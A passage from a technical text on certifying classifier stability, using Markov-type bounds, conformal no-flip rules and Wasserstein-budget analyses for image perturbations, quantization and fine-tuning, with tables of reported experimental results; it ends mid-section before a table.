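The experiments used four datasets: CIFAR-10, the somewhat larger photographs of STL-10, the images of landscapes and buildings, and the retinal scans. For each dataset, four convolutional networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were given a new final layer, and only that layer was trained. Repeating this with three random seeds gave 48 runs. Each run used 1,000 images for evaluation and a separate 1,000 for calibration.

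### Distance moved and labels flipped

The perturbations were six mild image operations. In each cell below, the first number is the mean Euclidean distance that the operation moved the images, and the second is the percentage of predictions that it flipped:

| Images | Rotation by 2° | 10% more brightness | Light Gaussian noise | 10% more contrast | Slight blur | JPEG compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
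| CIFAR-10 | 15.2 / 9.8 | 19.1 / 2.8 | 2.6 / 6.1 | 7.6 / 2.5 | 5.5 / 9.1 | 9.3 / 21.7 |
| STL-10 | 39.0 / 3.6 | 18.0 / 0.9 | 2.6 / 1.8 | 7.7 / 0.7 | 5.3 / 2.2 | 8.5 / 5.1 |
| Landscapes and buildings | 50.9 / 5.2 | 18.1 / 1.2 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 8.0 / 1.1 | 7.6 / 2.5 | 7.5 / 3.2 |
| Retinal scans | 0.0 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 3.7 | 2.6 / 21.9 | 5.4 / 3.6 | 6.1 / 14.9 | 0.6 / 2.3 |

Distance predicts flip rates poorly. Per unit of distance, JPEG compression flipped about 16 times as many CIFAR-10 predictions as brightening. Margins can't explain this, because both operations started from the same clean images. Across the six operations, the rank correlation between distance and flip rate is only 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and the same on the landscapes and buildings. The noise moved the images by 2.6 on every dataset, but its flip rate ranged from 1.8% to 21.9%. Smaller margins on the retinal scans may account for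 part of that range.

A bound based on output changes does better here, because it measures how strongly the network responds to each operation.

### Five bounds from the same measurements

For each operation, Kalita and Singh recorded cD, which is √2 times the Euclidean norm of the logit change, on the calibration images. Each bound limits how often cD reaches the new image's margin. Suppose that on 1,000 calibration images cD has a mean of 2, a mean square of 6 and a maximum of 9, and is at least 6 on 3% of the images. The third column of the table gives the resulting bounds for a new image with a margin of 6.

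The last two columns give the measured results. In each run, Kalita and Singh sorted the evaluation images into ten groups by margin and counted the flips in each group under each operation. That gave 48 × 10 × 6 = 2,880 comparisons, each on a group of about 100 images. The mean flip rate was 0.054.

| Bound | What it uses from the calibration set | Example, margin 6 | Mean bound | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
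| Worst-case shape | largest cD | 1 | 0.599 | 0.494 |
| Markov | mean of cD | 0.333 | 0.484 | 0.273 |
| Second moment | mean of (cD)² | 0.167 | 0.388 | 0.225 |
| Empirical tail | share with cD at or above the margin | 0.030 | 0.229 | 0.098 |
| Corrected tail | the same share plus an allowance | 0.069 | 0.268 | 0.148 (per image) |

The worst-case bound is one if the margin is below the largest calibration change and zero otherwise. It was one throughout 55% of the groups. It has the same form as the Lipschitz bound with a budget but uses no computed Lipschitz constant. A real Lipschitz bound would be one at least as often, because a valid constant, with a budget that covers the calibration images, has to allow for at least the largest change among them. With layer products in the millions, like those of the ResNet-18 collection, it would probably be one for every image. The worst-case bound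 is also not guaranteed to hold for a new image, because the change for that image can exceed the largest calibration change.

Markov's inequality gives an average bound of 0.484, roughly twice the empirical tail of 0.229. The empirical tail is 4.2 times the flip rate, mainly because it ignores the direction of the output change. In these experiments, ignoring direction therefore loosened the bound more than using only the mean did. This need not hold for images with large margins, because the averages depend heavily on groups with small margins, where every bound is close to one and Markov's inequality can add little.

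The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. It suits upper bounds poorly because it penalises them for sitting above the flip rate. A forecast that no label ever flips would score at most 0.054 here, which beats all five bounds, although it is useless as a guarantee. The corrected tail's score isn't comparable with the others because it compares the bound with each image's outcome, which is zero or one, instead of with a group's flip rate. The mean bound, together with how often the flip rate exceeded the bound, is more informative.

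The flip rate exceeded the empirical tail in 0.07% of the groups, which is two of the 2,880. Some excess is possible because a sample of 1,000 can understate the true tail. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality corrects for this. For n independent calibration images, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the true tail is nowhere more than

√(ln 20 / (2n))

above the empirical one. This is the same allowance that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single average, but it holds for every margin at once. For 1,000 images it is 0.039, which is the whole difference between 0.229 and 0.268. The allowance also sets a floor, because the corrected bound can never fall below 0.039, however large the margin. Lowering the floor to 0.01 would take about 15,000 calibration images.

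When Kalita and Singh added 36 runs with vision transformers, the corrected tail averaged 0.235, and the flip rate exceeded it in none of 5,040 groups. The correction alone can't explain the absence of violations, since each 95% guarantee may fail one time in twenty. The flip rate stayed below the tail mostly because some output changes point in directions that don't flip the label.

The correction covers the output change of a randomly drawn image, but not that of an image with a particular margin. Suppose nine images in ten have a margin of 10 and outputs that never change, while the tenth has a margin of 1 and a cD of exactly 1. The tail probability at 1 is then 0.1, but every image with a margin of 1 may flip. The Markov and second-moment bounds have the same weakness when their averages come from other images. This weakness seems to have mattered little in the experiments, because the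 rank correlation between margin and output change was −0.02 for the convolutional networks.

These figures describe small images and mild operations. Five of the six operations are deterministic, so each either flips a given image's label or doesn't, and the measured rates are the shares of images whose labels flipped. The 2,880 groups include 120 in which the rotation left the retinal scans unchanged, so the corrected tail was at its floor of 0.039 and the other four bounds were trivially zero. These 120 groups lower all the averages slightly.

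### The conformal no-flip rule

Kalita and Singh also propose a rule that stays valid even when margin and output change are related. For each calibration image, let R be the largest cD among the six operations. Choose a level β, such as 0.05, and let q be the m-th smallest of the n calibration values, where

m = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − β)⌉.

The rule certifies a new image if its margin is greater than q, and it guarantees

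P(the image is certified and some operation flips it) ≤ β.

If some operation flips a certified image, then cD for that operation is at least the margin, which is greater than q. The image's R is then also greater than q. So the probability of a certified image flipping is at most the probability that R exceeds q.

The second step assumes that the n + 1 values of R are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. This holds, for example, when all the images are drawn at random from one population. The new image's R is then equally likely to take any rank. With 1,000 calibration images and β = 0.05, q is the 951st smallest calibration value, so the new R exceeds q only if it is among the 50 largest of the 1,001 values. This has probability at most 50/1,001, just under 0.05. The step is an example of conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive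 guarantees from such ranks.

The rule doesn't require correct labels, a Lipschitz constant or a perturbation budget. It doesn't use perturbed versions of a new image either, so each new image takes a single pass through the network.

Markov's inequality could also supply a threshold. The probability that R reaches 20 times its mean is at most 0.05, so a margin above 20 times the mean would give the same guarantee. The true 95th percentile of R is at most this threshold and usually much lower. For an exponential distribution, for example, the 95th percentile is about three times the mean. Apart from sampling error, the conformal threshold therefore certifies at least as many images as the Markov threshold.

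These are the results over all 84 runs:

| Level β | Images certified | Certified and flipped, mean | Certified and flipped, worst run | Runs above β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 12.6% | 0.0000 | 0.001 | 0 of 84 |
| 0.05 | 23.2% | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0 of 84 |
| 0.10 | 29.5% | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0 of 84 |

The absence of violations is weak evidence for the theory. A violation at β = 0.05 would have required more than 50 of 1,000 images to be certified and still have their labels flipped, and the worst run had three. Kalita and Singh therefore checked how often R itself exceeded q, which has no such slack. At each level, that rate was significantly above β in 6 of the 84 runs, when chance alone would give about 4. This fits the assumption reasonably well. The retinal scans are a partial exception, since their calibration images came from a set with different class proportions, so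 the guarantee doesn't formally cover them.

At β = 0.05, the rule certified 63.5% of STL-10 images for the transformers but only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for the convolutional networks, whose margins were small compared with their output changes.

### What the guarantee allows among certified images

The guarantee limits the probability that an image is both certified and flipped. A user who relies on the certificate may care more about the flip rate among certified images, which is that probability divided by the share of images certified. The implied limit on this rate is 0.05/0.232, or about 0.22, at β = 0.05 and 0.34 at β = 0.10. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the rule certified less than 5% of images at β = 0.05, so every certified image could have flipped without violating the guarantee.

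The observed rate was far lower: about 0.1% of certified images flipped for β = 0.05. If margin and output change were independent, at most 5% of certified images could have R above q, so the bound would be 5% instead of 22%. The observed rate is also low because many certified images have margins well above q, and most output changes are in directions that don't flip the label.

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish the same two kinds of guarantee. They recommend limiting the joint event when total harm must stay within a fixed amount, and limiting the rate among accepted cases when only low-risk cases should be accepted. A joint limit permits a rule that accepts a few cases, all of them risky. To control the joint event, they compute a non-negative number E for each case such that the product of E and the harm has a mean of at most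 one, and they accept the case when E is at least 1/α, where α is the permitted risk. The guarantee follows from the indicator argument that proves Markov's inequality. An accepted case has αE ≥ 1, so the accepted harm never exceeds α times that product, and its mean is at most α.

The rate among accepted cases is harder to control. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) attributes this to the randomness of the denominator, the share of cases accepted. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) notes that selecting inputs also disturbs their exchangeability with the calibration set, so the usual proof needs modification.

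A joint limit can also be too easy to meet. On STL-10, one of Kalita and Singh's transformers kept its label in 99.3% of cases, averaged over the six operations. So at most 6 × 0.7% = 4.2% of the images can have flipped under at least one operation, and a rule that certified every image would have met the 5% limit.

Computing R on a calibration image also reveals whether its label flipped, so one can improve the threshold by calibrating on the flips themselves. The new threshold is the lowest one for which the number of calibration images that flipped despite a margin above it, plus one, is at most β(n + 1). This is an instance of conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, and it gives the same joint guarantee if the pairs of margins and flips are exchangeable. The new threshold is never higher than q, because every calibration image that flipped despite a margin above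 q also has an R above q. With 1,000 images and β = 0.05, at most 49 images have such an R, which is few enough for q to meet the condition. However, the rule based on the size of R stays valid if the distribution of margins changes, as long as the values of R remain exchangeable.

### Images from a different distribution

Neither rule is guaranteed to hold if new images respond differently from the calibration set. Kalita and Singh applied the threshold from clean CIFAR-10 images to artificially corrupted ones. It certified 0.02% to 0.8% of the corrupted images, compared with 0.1% to 3.3% of the clean ones. None of the certified corrupted images changed its label.

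That result is reassuring, but it is a weak test of the guarantee. At most 0.8% of images were certified, so the joint rate couldn't have exceeded even the strictest level of 1%, no matter how many labels flipped. A shift that enlarged the output changes without shrinking the margins would be a harder test. Calibration needs no correct labels, so an engineer who suspects a shift can recompute the threshold on recent images, as long as they resemble future ones.

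### Cheap tests for worst-case perturbations

The six operations are fixed in advance, but an adversary wouldn't be limited to them. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* presents ProxC, which gives a similar joint guarantee for the worst perturbation within a distance r of each image. It builds on randomized smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. A small change to the image changes the vote shares only slightly, so if the winning label leads by enough, no perturbation within r can change the result. Proving this takes about 2,000 passes through the network per image.

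Because this certificate takes a lot of computation, ProxC runs it only on a few hundred calibration images, which don't need correct labels. For a new image, ProxC adds noise once and accepts the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold. During calibration, it counts an accepted image as a possible mistake if the certificate failed on it, and it sets the threshold so that possible mistakes are rare. Images that the certificate covers don't count as possible mistakes because their labels can't flip.

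An attacker can also push an image towards acceptance. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, moving the image by r can raise an acceptance probability p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To guarantee 5% with σ = 0.5, ProxC therefore calibrates to stricter levels, 2.97% at r = 0.12 and 0.41% at r = 0.5.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a guaranteed joint rate of 5%, the results were:

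| Distance r | Certified by smoothing | Accepted by ProxC | Accepted without a smoothing certificate | Implied limit among accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.29% | 8.9% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.25% | 10.8% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.26% | 17.2% |

The fourth column is an upper limit on the accepted images that can flip, since an image without a certificate may still be stable. At r = 0.75, ProxC accepted no images. It needed 51 passes per image, 50 of them for the majority vote that chooses the label. In another mode, the system runs the slower certificate whenever the faster test rejects an image. At r = 0.14, this raised the accepted share to 72.4% and took an average of 829 passes per image.

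These distances are much smaller than those of ordinary disturbances. Kalita and Singh's light noise moved images of the same input size by 2.6 on average, more than five times the largest distance in the table. ProxC covers every direction within a small ball, while the no-flip rule covers six particular changes, most of them far larger.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also breaks down the mistakes by class and score. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, smoothing couldn't certify 6.0% of the accepted images. The figure was 12.4% for deer and 12.0% for cats, which ProxC seldom accepted, and 3.8% for ships. The risk was 10% to 11% for images that scored just above the threshold and 0.1% for those in the top tenth of scores.

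The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the mistake rate with a single set can exceed it. At r = 0.12, over 500 random choices of the calibration set, the mistake rate had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points with 100 calibration images and 0.8 points with 500 images. The no-flip rule's guarantee is an average too. With 1,000 calibration images and β = 0.05, the probability that R exceeds q has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points across calibration sets.

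## What can be said about the share of inputs that flip?

If an adversary may choose the worst perturbation for each input, the perturbation is no longer random, but the input can still be drawn at random. Markov's inequality then bounds the share of inputs whose labels flip, rather than the probability that a particular input's label flips.

### Splitting the inputs by margin

Draw an input at random and let D be the largest output change that any allowed perturbation can cause for it. The margin γ now varies from input to input along with D, so Markov's inequality needs a fixed number τ as its threshold. If a label flips, cD is at least γ. Either γ is at most τ, or cD is greater than τ. Hence, for every τ > 0,

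P(flip) ≤ P(γ ≤ τ) + P(cD ≥ τ) ≤ P(γ ≤ τ) + cE[D]/τ.

With a larger τ, more inputs count as having small margins, but fewer output changes reach the threshold. Suppose the margins are uniform between 0 and 10 and cE[D] is 0.1. The bound is then τ/10 + 0.1/τ, which has its minimum of 0.2 at τ = 1, so at most a fifth of the inputs can flip. With the best τ, the bound in this example is proportional to the square root of the mean output change, so halving the bound requires reducing that mean to a quarter of its value.

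The split holds no matter how margins and output changes are related. It also holds when the model changes instead of the input, such as when an engineer rounds its weights. If the margins come from a sample, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz allowance covers every τ at once, so the engineer can choose τ after looking at the sample.

Local Lipschitz constants can be used to bound the mean output change, E[D]. With a budget of ε, an input's largest output change is at most ε times its local constant, so E[D] is at most ε times the average local constant. A few inputs in very steep regions raise this average much less than they would raise a global constant. For a budget of 0.05 and local constants that average 1.41, cE[D] is at most 0.1 in the Euclidean norm. However, if both the margin and the local constant are known for each input, the deterministic certificate can be checked directly, and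 the share of inputs that fail it is never higher than the bound from the split. The split is therefore useful mainly when the margins and local constants come from different inputs, such as margins logged for a million images and local constants computed for a few hundred.

### Averaging the flip bound over the margins

A smaller bound is possible if the mean output change is the same at every margin. The Markov flip bound then applies to each margin separately. In the example, the flip probability at margin γ is at most min(1, 0.1/γ), and the average over margins from 0 to 10 is

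(0.1 + 0.1 × ln 100)/10 = 0.056.

Kalita and Singh found almost no correlation between margin and output change for their convolutional networks, which makes the assumption plausible for the mild image operations they used. The assumption may still fail for worst-case perturbations.

The cap at one is essential here because the average of 0.1/γ is infinite without it. Margins between 5 and 10 contribute 0.0069 to that average, margins between 2.5 and 5 contribute the same amount, and so does every further halving of the range, without end. The uncapped average is also infinite for any distribution of margins with a positive density at zero, if the mean output change stays positive there.

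This is easy to miss in practice because the average over a finite test set is always finite. Among 1,000 images with uniform margins, the smallest margin is typically around 0.01, and it adds 0.01 to the average. If one margin were 0.0001, that image alone would add 1.

### Fisher information and small balls

*Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* uses the split to cover every perturbation in a ball of radius ε at once. Its classifiers turn an input into a random feature, for example by adding noise inside the network, and then predict the label that results most often. Here the margin γ is the gap between the two largest label probabilities.

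The bound depends on the Fisher information F(x), which measures how quickly the feature's distribution changes as the input moves. It is the mean squared length of the gradient, with respect to the input, of the logarithm of the feature's density. The argument has four steps:

1. For any point within ε of x, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the feature's distribution there and its distribution at x is at most ε²F(x)/2, plus a remainder. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ.
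2. Pinsker's inequality converts the divergence into a limit on differences in probability. The margin can therefore change by at most √(ε²F(x) + remainder) anywhere in the ball.
3. Markov's inequality, applied to the square of the largest margin change, bounds the share of inputs for which that change exceeds τ.
4. An input is safe if its margin is above τ and its largest margin change is not.

The result is

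P(some perturbation in the ball flips the label) ≤ P(γ ≤ τ) + (ε²E[F(x)] + o(ε²))/τ².

The term o(ε²) is a remainder that becomes negligible compared with ε² as ε shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that this happens at the same rate for all inputs, which holds if the third derivatives of the feature's density have a common bound.

At any fixed ε, however, the remainder can make up nearly all of the bound. Suppose the label is the value of a random two-valued feature, which equals 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). The paper shows that F(x) is then the squared norm of w times the product of the two label probabilities. If w has norm 1,000 and every input lies 0.05 from the decision boundary, the less likely label has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so F(x) is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and every margin is almost exactly 1. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, the bound without its remainder is below 10⁻¹⁷,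 but an adversary who can move inputs by 0.1 can push all of them across the boundary.

The lemma therefore covers only very small perturbations, and it doesn't give a certificate at a stated ε without a bound on the remainder. A Lipschitz constant can provide one in some cases. If the feature is a network's output plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the output has Lipschitz constant L, the divergence is at most ε²L²/(2σ²), with no remainder. The margin then changes by at most εL/σ. This limit applies to every input, so the label can't flip on any input with a larger margin, and Markov's inequality gives no further information.

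### Knowledge continuity

Distances between inputs are hard to define for text, because changing one word may or may not change the meaning. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) instead measures distances inside the network. It takes two random labelled examples and divides the difference between their losses by the distance between their representations in a chosen hidden layer. An example's volatility is the mean of this ratio when that example is fixed and the other is random. A model is knowledge continuous at a given level if V, the mean volatility over all examples, is below that level.

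Markov's inequality gives a simple result about pairs. If two examples lie closer than s and their losses differ by more than h, their ratio is above h/s. So

P(two random examples lie closer than s and their losses differ by more than h) ≤ Vs/h.

The main theorem of Sun and colleagues concerns a reference set A of examples and a random example whose representation lies within s of A's. It bounds the probability that this example's loss differs from a random example's by more than h on average. When the representation space is unbounded, the stated bound is Vs/(h(1 − P(A))). The probability is over draws from the data distribution, so it applies to naturally occurring texts near A, not to an adversary's edits to one text.

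As written, this theorem appears to be false. Suppose 99% of examples have a loss of 0, the other 1% have a loss of 1, and the two groups lie at least 100 apart in the hidden layer. No pair has a ratio above 0.01, so V is at most 0.01. Let A be the rare group, with s = 1 and h = 0.5. The theorem then limits the probability to about 0.02. But every example within 1 of A belongs to the rare group, and its loss differs from a random example's by 0.99 on average, so the probability is 1. The proof wrongly uses a bound on loss differences between nearby examples as a bound on differences from the whole population.

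The proof of a corollary about labels has a related gap. It applies Markov's inequality to the ratio of output distance to input distance for two random data points, then assumes that the resulting threshold is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network, which would protect a data point against every small perturbation. But a perturbed input usually isn't a data point, and an average over pairs of data points doesn't limit the network's output between them. Suppose all the data lie at whole numbers on a line, and a classifier's score is 1 at each of them but dips to −1 halfway between neighbours. The ratio is zero for every pair of data points, yet moving a data point by 0.5 towards a neighbour flips its label.

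Volatility still seems useful as a diagnostic and in training. Across a range of language models that classify film reviews, the mean volatility over all layers explained 35% of the variance in how often TextFooler, an automated attack on text classifiers, succeeded. Adding a volatility penalty to training raised the accuracy of BERT, an older language model, from 47.9% to 75.1% under this attack and from 93.6% to 94.8% on unmodified reviews.

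### An adversary with an average budget

Markov's inequality is exact against an adversary limited only in the average perturbation size. Suppose the score is the linear one from the Gaussian noise example, where cL is 1, and every input lies at distance 1 from the threshold, so every margin is 1. If the average perturbation size is limited to 0.1, the Markov bound on the share of flips is 0.1/1 = 0.1. The adversary can reach this bound by moving a tenth of the inputs by 1 each and leaving the rest alone. If the limit of 0.1 applied to each input instead, the adversary couldn't flip any of them.

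Inputs usually lie at different distances from the decision boundary, and the best strategy is then to flip the nearest ones first until the budget runs out. Let r be an input's distance to the nearest flip, and let ε now be the average budget. The largest share that the adversary can flip is the smallest value, over all τ > 0, of

ε/τ + E[max(0, 1 − r/τ)].

Blanchet and Murthy (2016) prove a much more general form of this result in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* and apply it to problems such as an insurer's probability of ruin. The adversary can't do better. A flipped input has moved by at least r, so its perturbation size divided by τ, plus max(0, 1 − r/τ), is at least 1. For an input that doesn't flip, the same sum is at least 0. Averaging over all inputs gives the bound, as in the proof of Markov's inequality.

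Replacing max(0, 1 − r/τ) with 1 whenever r is at most τ, and with 0 otherwise, gives the split by margin again, with distances in place of margins. The split loses accuracy in this replacement. If the distances are uniform between 0 and 10 and the average budget is 0.1, the split gives a bound of 0.2. The adversary's best strategy is to flip every input closer than 1.41. These inputs make up 14.1% of the total and are 0.71 from a flip on average, so flipping them uses exactly the average budget of 0.1. The split's bound is therefore too high by a factor of √2 here, and the distances and average budget alone cannot give a bound below 0.141.

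Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, treat the same strategy as a fractional knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag with the items that give the most value per unit of weight. They show that for a very small budget ε, the worst-case error is the share of inputs already misclassified plus ε divided by the smallest distance among the correctly classified inputs. The added term is the Markov bound with that distance as its threshold. The formula holds only until the budget is large enough to flip one input outright. In a test set of 10,000 equally weighted images whose smallest distance is 0.5, that happens at an average budget of 0.00005.

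The exact distances are hard to compute for a neural network, but we can bound them from both sides. A Lipschitz constant guarantees that r is at least γ/(cL), and putting this lower bound in the formula gives an upper bound on the share of inputs that flip. A successful attack shows that r is at most the size of the perturbation it used, which gives a lower bound on the share that an adversary can flip.

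### Shifts of the whole distribution

The average budget can also be read as a limit on the Wasserstein distance of order 1 between two populations of inputs, which is the smallest average distance the inputs of one population must move to produce the other. This limit covers any new population that an adversary with that budget could create, even if it arises from a change of season, camera or lighting.

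For other orders p, the mean of the p-th power of the distance moved may be at most ε^p. If every input lies at distance r, Markov's inequality applied to this power limits the share of flips to (ε/r)^p. With ε = 0.1 and r = 1, the limit is 10% for order 1, 1% for order 2 and 0.01% for order 4. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) notes that infinite order corresponds to an adversary with the same size limit for each input. The deterministic certificate already guarantees that this adversary flips no labels in the example.

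The choice of average makes a large difference to real networks too. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, attacked one ResNet-18 for each of three image datasets. They searched for misclassified images close to each original and then used a linear programme to decide how to spend the budget. They measured a perturbation's size by its largest change to any pixel value, with a budget of 8/255 of the full range for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks reached, in per cent:

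| Images | No attack | Limit for each image | Limit on the root mean square | Limit on the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6 | 55.5 | 25.2 | 12.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.5 | 27.7 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | 52.9 | 25.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack with a limit on the mean perturbation made the network misclassify another 71.7% of the images. Since the mean over all images was at most 8/255, the images it flipped needed only about 11/255 on average. A limit for each image leaves much of the allowance unused, because some images flip with far less and others can't flip within it. The true worst-case accuracies may be lower, because a better attack could find closer misclassified images.

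Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid the network's Lipschitz constant by adding random noise to each input before the network classifies it. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and a shift of Wasserstein distance ε, they prove that the noisy classifier's accuracy changes by at most

erf(ε/(2√2σ)),

where erf is the error function. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 8 percentage points for σ = 0.5 and 38 points for σ = 0.1.

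The proof compares the noise distributions around the original and the shifted input. The closer the two inputs are, the more these distributions overlap, and the less the accuracy of a network that receives only the noisy version can differ between them. This possible difference in accuracy is a concave function of the distance, so each further step adds less than the last. The average of a concave function is at most its value at the average, so a limit on the average distance also limits the average difference in accuracy.

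This guarantee holds for any network, and the classifier needs only one noisy copy of each input, but more noise usually lowers the accuracy from which the guarantee starts. The theorem also covers label stability if we replace the correct label with the network's own prediction on the clean input. Kumar and colleagues can also measure a shift by the strength of a colour change instead of the distance in pixel values, which would be very large for a visible colour change.

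### Why a share protects no particular input

When distances are uniform, an average-budget adversary flips 14.1% of the inputs, and these are exactly the inputs closer than 1.41. An input at distance 0.5 is therefore certain to flip, even though 85.9% of inputs are safe.

A large margin doesn't solve the problem if only the overall mean is known. Return to margins that are uniform between 0 and 10, with a mean cD of 0.1 over all inputs. For inputs with margins above some level t, Markov's inequality limits the flip rate to 0.1/t divided by the share of such inputs:

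| Inputs considered | Share of all inputs | Limit on their flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Margin above 5 | 50% | 0.04 |
| Margin above 9 | 10% | 0.11 |
| Margin above 9.9 | 1% | 1 |

The limit is useless for the inputs with the largest margins because there are so few of them. If cD were 10 for exactly those 1% of inputs and 0 for all others, the mean would still be 0.1, and only the inputs that looked safest would flip.

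The same problem affects any small group, such as patients with a rare disease. If labels flip for 1% of all patients, they could flip for every patient in a group that makes up 1% of the total. The mean output change within the group gives a bound on the group's flip rate, but that rate is again an average over its members.

When both the input and the perturbation are random, each input has its own flip probability, and the mean of these probabilities is the overall flip rate. Markov's inequality then limits the share of inputs that can have a high flip probability. If the overall rate is 1%, at most 10% of inputs can have a flip probability of 10% or more, and at most 2% can have one of 50% or more. Identifying these inputs requires information about each one, such as a deterministic certificate or a count of flips under perturbations of it.

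## What if the model is perturbed instead of the input?

Storing a network's weights with fewer bits, running it in another number format or training it further also changes its outputs. A label can still flip only if cD reaches the margin. Usually there is only one changed model, so the flip probability is the share of inputs that the old and new models label differently.

### Rounding a linear classifier

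In *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning*, Sakr, Patil and colleagues (2016) derived a flip bound for a linear classifier under quantization, which means storing numbers with fewer bits. They wanted to know how few bits a battery-powered device could use. The classifier computes w·x + b and uses the sign of the result to choose the class, so the margin γ is |w·x + b|. With B bits for numbers between −1 and 1, the rounding step is 2^(1−B). Let Δₓ be the step for the inputs and Δ_f the step for the weights and b.

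Rounding adds errors qₓ, q_w and q_b to x, w and b, which changes the score by

w·qₓ + q_w·x + q_b + q_w·qₓ.

Sakr and colleagues drop the last term, a product of two small errors. They treat every rounding error as independent and uniform over one step, centred on zero, which gives it a variance of Δ²/12. The variance of the score change for input x is then

V = (Δₓ²‖w‖² + Δ_f²(‖x‖² + 1)) / 12.

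By Chebyshev's inequality, the score changes by γ or more with probability at most V/γ². The errors are symmetric, so only half of these changes go towards the other class, and the 12 becomes 24. Averaging over the inputs gives

P(flip) ≤ (1/24) · E[(Δₓ²‖w‖² + Δ_f²(‖x‖² + 1)) / γ²].

If all inputs have the same norm, this is V/2 times the mean inverse squared margin. The result is slightly approximate because the dropped term adds a little variance and can break the symmetry.

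For example, take 16 input values, with w and every x of norm 2, and use five bits for the inputs and six for the weights. The steps are 1/16 and 1/32, so V is 0.00171 and the score change has a standard deviation of 0.041. Suppose the inputs have three different margins:

| Margin | Share of inputs | V/(2γ²) | Contribution to the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 0.00085 | 0.0008 |
| 0.2 | 9% | 0.021 | 0.0019 |
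| 0.02 | 1% | 2.14 | 0.0214 |

The bound is 0.024, and nearly 90% of it comes from the 1% of inputs with the smallest margin. Symmetric errors can't flip a label more than half the time, so the bound for those inputs can be capped at 0.5, which lowers the total to 0.0077. If the score change is roughly normal, the actual flip rate is about 0.003. The largest possible score change is 0.40, so the labels of inputs with a margin of 1 can't flip. Adding one bit to both inputs and weights would divide V and the uncapped bound by four.

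Like the mean of 1/γ, the mean inverse squared margin is infinite if the margins have a positive density at zero. The bound also averages over random errors in the weights. A device has one fixed set of these errors, so its own flip rate can be higher.

On a breast cancer dataset, the bound required six-bit weights and five-bit inputs to keep the flip rate below 1%. In simulations with six-bit weights, five-bit inputs were enough to reach the target accuracy. Sakr and colleagues estimated that the low-precision design, with ten bits for the training updates, would use 5.3 times less energy than one with 16 bits throughout.

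### Bounds that hold for any kind of error

Splitting the inputs by margin avoids the infinite average and needs no assumption about the rounding errors. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (Xiao and Cao, 2026) applies this split to vector search, which finds the stored items whose vectors are nearest to a query's. Compressing each coordinate to one or two bits speeds up the search but distorts the distances. The search repeatedly compares two items to find which is closer to the query, so each comparison is a two-class decision whose margin γ is the gap between the two exact distances. The paper's close-call theorem is a true bound, the same as the split before Markov's inequality is applied but with the error in that gap in place of cD.

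Xiao and Cao measured flips by comparing the true nearest neighbour of each of 160 queries with the 31 other candidates in its set. With two-bit versions of text vectors from the company Cohere, 5.83% of the comparisons flipped. Nearly half (48.6%) of the comparisons flipped when the margin was less than a quarter of the error's standard deviation. When it was more than five standard deviations, all 309 comparisons kept their order. Combining the split with a fitted tail for the errors gave a value of 0.55, more than nine times the observed rate. This value depends on the fit, although the theorem itself is exact.

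Rotating the vectors before compressing them made the distances more accurate, raising their rank correlation with the exact ones from 0.75 to 0.91, but the flip rate rose to 8.81%. Both distances in a comparison involve the same compressed query, and an error that shifts both equally cancels, just as the cat photograph kept its label when all three logits rose by 2. Rotation lowered the correlation between the two errors from 0.87 to 0.44, so less of the error cancelled. Xiao and Cao add that rotation also changes the bias and size of the errors, so the lost cancellation explains only part of the increase in flips.

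On three datasets, the share of margins below τ grew roughly as τ to the power 1.5 or 1.6. If this pattern continues down to zero, the mean of 1/γ is finite, but the mean of 1/γ², which the 2016 bound uses, is infinite.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, combine the split with Markov's inequality to study fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on examples of the desired answers. For two candidate tokens, which are words or pieces of words, let γ be the preferred token's lead before training. Let S be the amount by which the lead shrinks, with S = 0 if it grows. The order can reverse only if S is at least γ, so for every τ > 0

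P(reversal) ≤ P(γ < τ) + E[S]/τ.

This bound also holds. S doesn't count leads that grow, so it leaves out many of the harmless changes that a norm of the logit change would include.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on about 61,000 conversations and checked it on 998 others. At each position they took the ten tokens that the original model rated highest, leaving out the actual next token, and compared every pair:

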